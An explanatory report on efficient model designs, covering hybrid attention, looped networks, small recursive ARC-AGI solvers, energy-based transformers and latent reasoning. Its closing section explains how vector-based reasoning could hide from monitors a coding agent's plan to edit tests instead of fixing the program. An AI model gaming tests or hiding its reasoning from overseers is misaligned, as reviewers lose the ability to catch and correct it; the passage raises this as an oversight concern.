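Other developers have made similar choices. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss among the models that use full attention in a minority of layers and linear or short-range attention in the rest. Its method is meant to speed up the full-attention layers, which still take longer to run as the text grows.

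A developer may not have to pretrain a hybrid from scratch. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) studies how to convert an existing transformer into one. The main difficulty is deciding which layers must keep full attention.

### Running the same layers several times

A looped network instead reduces the number of weights that must be stored. Suppose an ordinary transformer has 24 layers, each with its own weights. A looped version could have eight layers and run them three times. It would store a third as many layer weights but do the same amount of computation per token.

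By the rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter per training token, a model with 1 billion parameters that loops through all its layers four times takes 24 billion FLOPs per token, the same as an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters. At two bytes per weight, the looped model needs 2 gigabytes for its weights and the ordinary one needs 8.

So the saving depends on whether the comparison matches only training data or also compute. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that looped models can beat larger standard transformers trained on the same data, though it calls gains at the frontier unproven. But the looped model may have used more compute per parameter. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* reports that with compute also matched, looped models do worse on loss and factual knowledge but match or beat ordinary models on reasoning tests. That makes sense if storing facts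 takes up weights while reasoning needs more steps of computation.

*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* found that plain looped models had a higher loss than ordinary transformers for the same compute. Adding a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many feedforward blocks, closed the gap. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the looped model with experts averaged 37.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the ordinary transformer, and stored 216 million parameters instead of 246 million. But a model with experts and no looping scaled better than both, so in these experiments looping made worse use of compute with or without experts.

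Looping looks better when memory is the limit. *Parcae* (2026) fixed the number of parameters at 140 or 370 million and found that the best use of a larger training budget was to increase both the number of loops and the amount of data. Running extra loops after training also helped, but the gains levelled off. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes looping as a way to improve quality by using more compute without adding parameters, whereas experts improve it by adding parameters while compute stays the same.

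Looping could be worthwhile on a phone or a robot with little memory. It is less useful in a data centre, where one copy of the weights serves many users and arithmetic is often scarcer than memory. Looping also doesn't shrink the KV cache, because each pass produces its own keys and values unless the designer makes the passes share them. Fortune reported that OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. If it did, outsiders don't know whether it did so to save memory or to improve reasoning.

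### Small networks that solve puzzles

Researchers have made much stronger claims about efficiency for tiny networks that solve puzzles. The main test is ARC-AGI, in which a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of ARC-AGI-1.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM, 2025) has 27 million parameters and used about 1,000 training examples, with no pretraining on text. It has two recurrent parts, a slow one meant for planning and a fast one for details. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaced both with one network of 7 million parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes its loop:

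1. Start with the puzzle x, a provisional answer y and a vector z for intermediate work.
2. Update z several times, using x, y and the current z.
3. Use the new z to improve y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for up to 16 rounds.

TRM, which lacks HRM's two levels, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. This fits later analyses of HRM, including one by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), those analyses found that HRM's results came largely from repeated processing, not from its hierarchy.

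Recurrence may matter less on ARC-AGI than on other puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) found that recursive networks did much better than a non-recurrent one on Sudoku and mazes, where each deduction leads to the next, but that the non-recurrent network was competitive on ARC-AGI-1. The best system in the comparison scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% on ARC-AGI-2, with two guesses per puzzle.

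The training data also helps explain the scores. One reader of HRM's code, commenting on the 2025 forum post *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, concluded that the network probably trained on tasks from the evaluation set as well as the training set. This need not have revealed the answers, because every ARC puzzle comes with solved examples that the network could train on. But a network that has already trained on a puzzle's examples takes a different kind of test from a language model that sees them for the first time. TRM also relied on many altered copies of the training puzzles and on a label that identified each puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that it was unclear how much the network depended on these labels, as opposed to the grids.

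These scores looked impressive in 2025 next to those of language models thousands of times larger, but by July 2026 ARC Prize had verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per task, and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. The small networks may not have been tested on exactly the same puzzles, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 40 points.

Recurrent and looped networks may not be cheaper than transformers per puzzle. Suppose it costs $500 to train a small network for a set of 400 puzzles. That is $1.25 per puzzle, before counting the computation needed to solve them, and a new set may need another training run. Gemini cost far more to train, but Google can spread that cost over everything else the model does.

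The forum post predicted, with about 75% confidence, that before February 2026 work of this kind would produce a language model as good as GPT-4 with at most a tenth as many parameters. No such model seems to have appeared by then. One commenter compared an HRM trained only on ARC-AGI to an AlphaZero trained only on Go, which had a similar number of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, HRM's weights take up 54 megabytes, far too little to hold the facts, languages and programming interfaces that a general agent needs.

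A small solver could still be useful to an agent as a tool. But for Sudoku, an agent can already write or download an ordinary program that finds the exact answer, so the solver would have to be better than that program as well as cheaper to run than the language model.

### Energy-based transformers

HRM and energy-based models can both refine an answer without changing any weights, so the same forum post is misleading when it groups them as attempts at continual learning. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) proposes a transformer that takes a context and a possible prediction and outputs one number, the energy, which is low when the two fit together well.

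To make a prediction, the system starts with a guess y and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the energy E:

y ← y − η × (slope of E at y)

Suppose the energy is (y − 3)², the first guess is 0 and η is 0.25. The guess moves to 1.5, 2.25, then 2.625, and approaches 3. For text, the guess would be a set of probabilities for the next token. The system can take more steps on hard predictions and use the energy to measure how well each guess fits.

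Each step requires a forward pass to calculate the energy and a backward pass to find its slope. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so three steps need about nine times the arithmetic of an ordinary prediction. Training takes more computation still, because it has to account for how the weights affect each step.

The paper claims that its training method scales well, but acknowledges that energy-based models have traditionally been hard to scale and that no foundation model of this kind was publicly known. These models would have to improve faster with scale to make up for their extra arithmetic, and small experiments can't establish that such an advantage would last.

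### Reasoning that people cannot read

A looped language model can still write out its reasoning. Latent reasoning can remove that text. Wyatt and colleagues define latent reasoning as generating continuous vectors instead of tokens or alongside them. In COCONUT, one of their examples, the model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input without first choosing a word.

A vector can carry much more information than a token. Ord estimates that a token carries at most about 16 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536. The model might therefore need fewer steps, although it may not use the extra room well. Training becomes harder to run in parallel, because no dataset supplies the correct vector for each step of reasoning that isn't written out. Without those vectors, teacher forcing isn't possible, and the model has to compute the steps in order.

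Replacing written reasoning steps with vectors saves tokens, but it also removes text that people could use to check the model. If a coding agent writes that it plans to edit the tests instead of fixing the program, a reviewer or a monitoring program can stop it. Neither can spot that plan in a list of 4,096 numbers unless researchers have a reliable way to interpret the numbers. Written reasoning is an imperfect safeguard, because a model can leave out what determined its answer, and every transformer already does some computation that it doesn't write down. Still, a developer who switches to vectors to save money may have to spend some of the savings on new ways to inspect the model.
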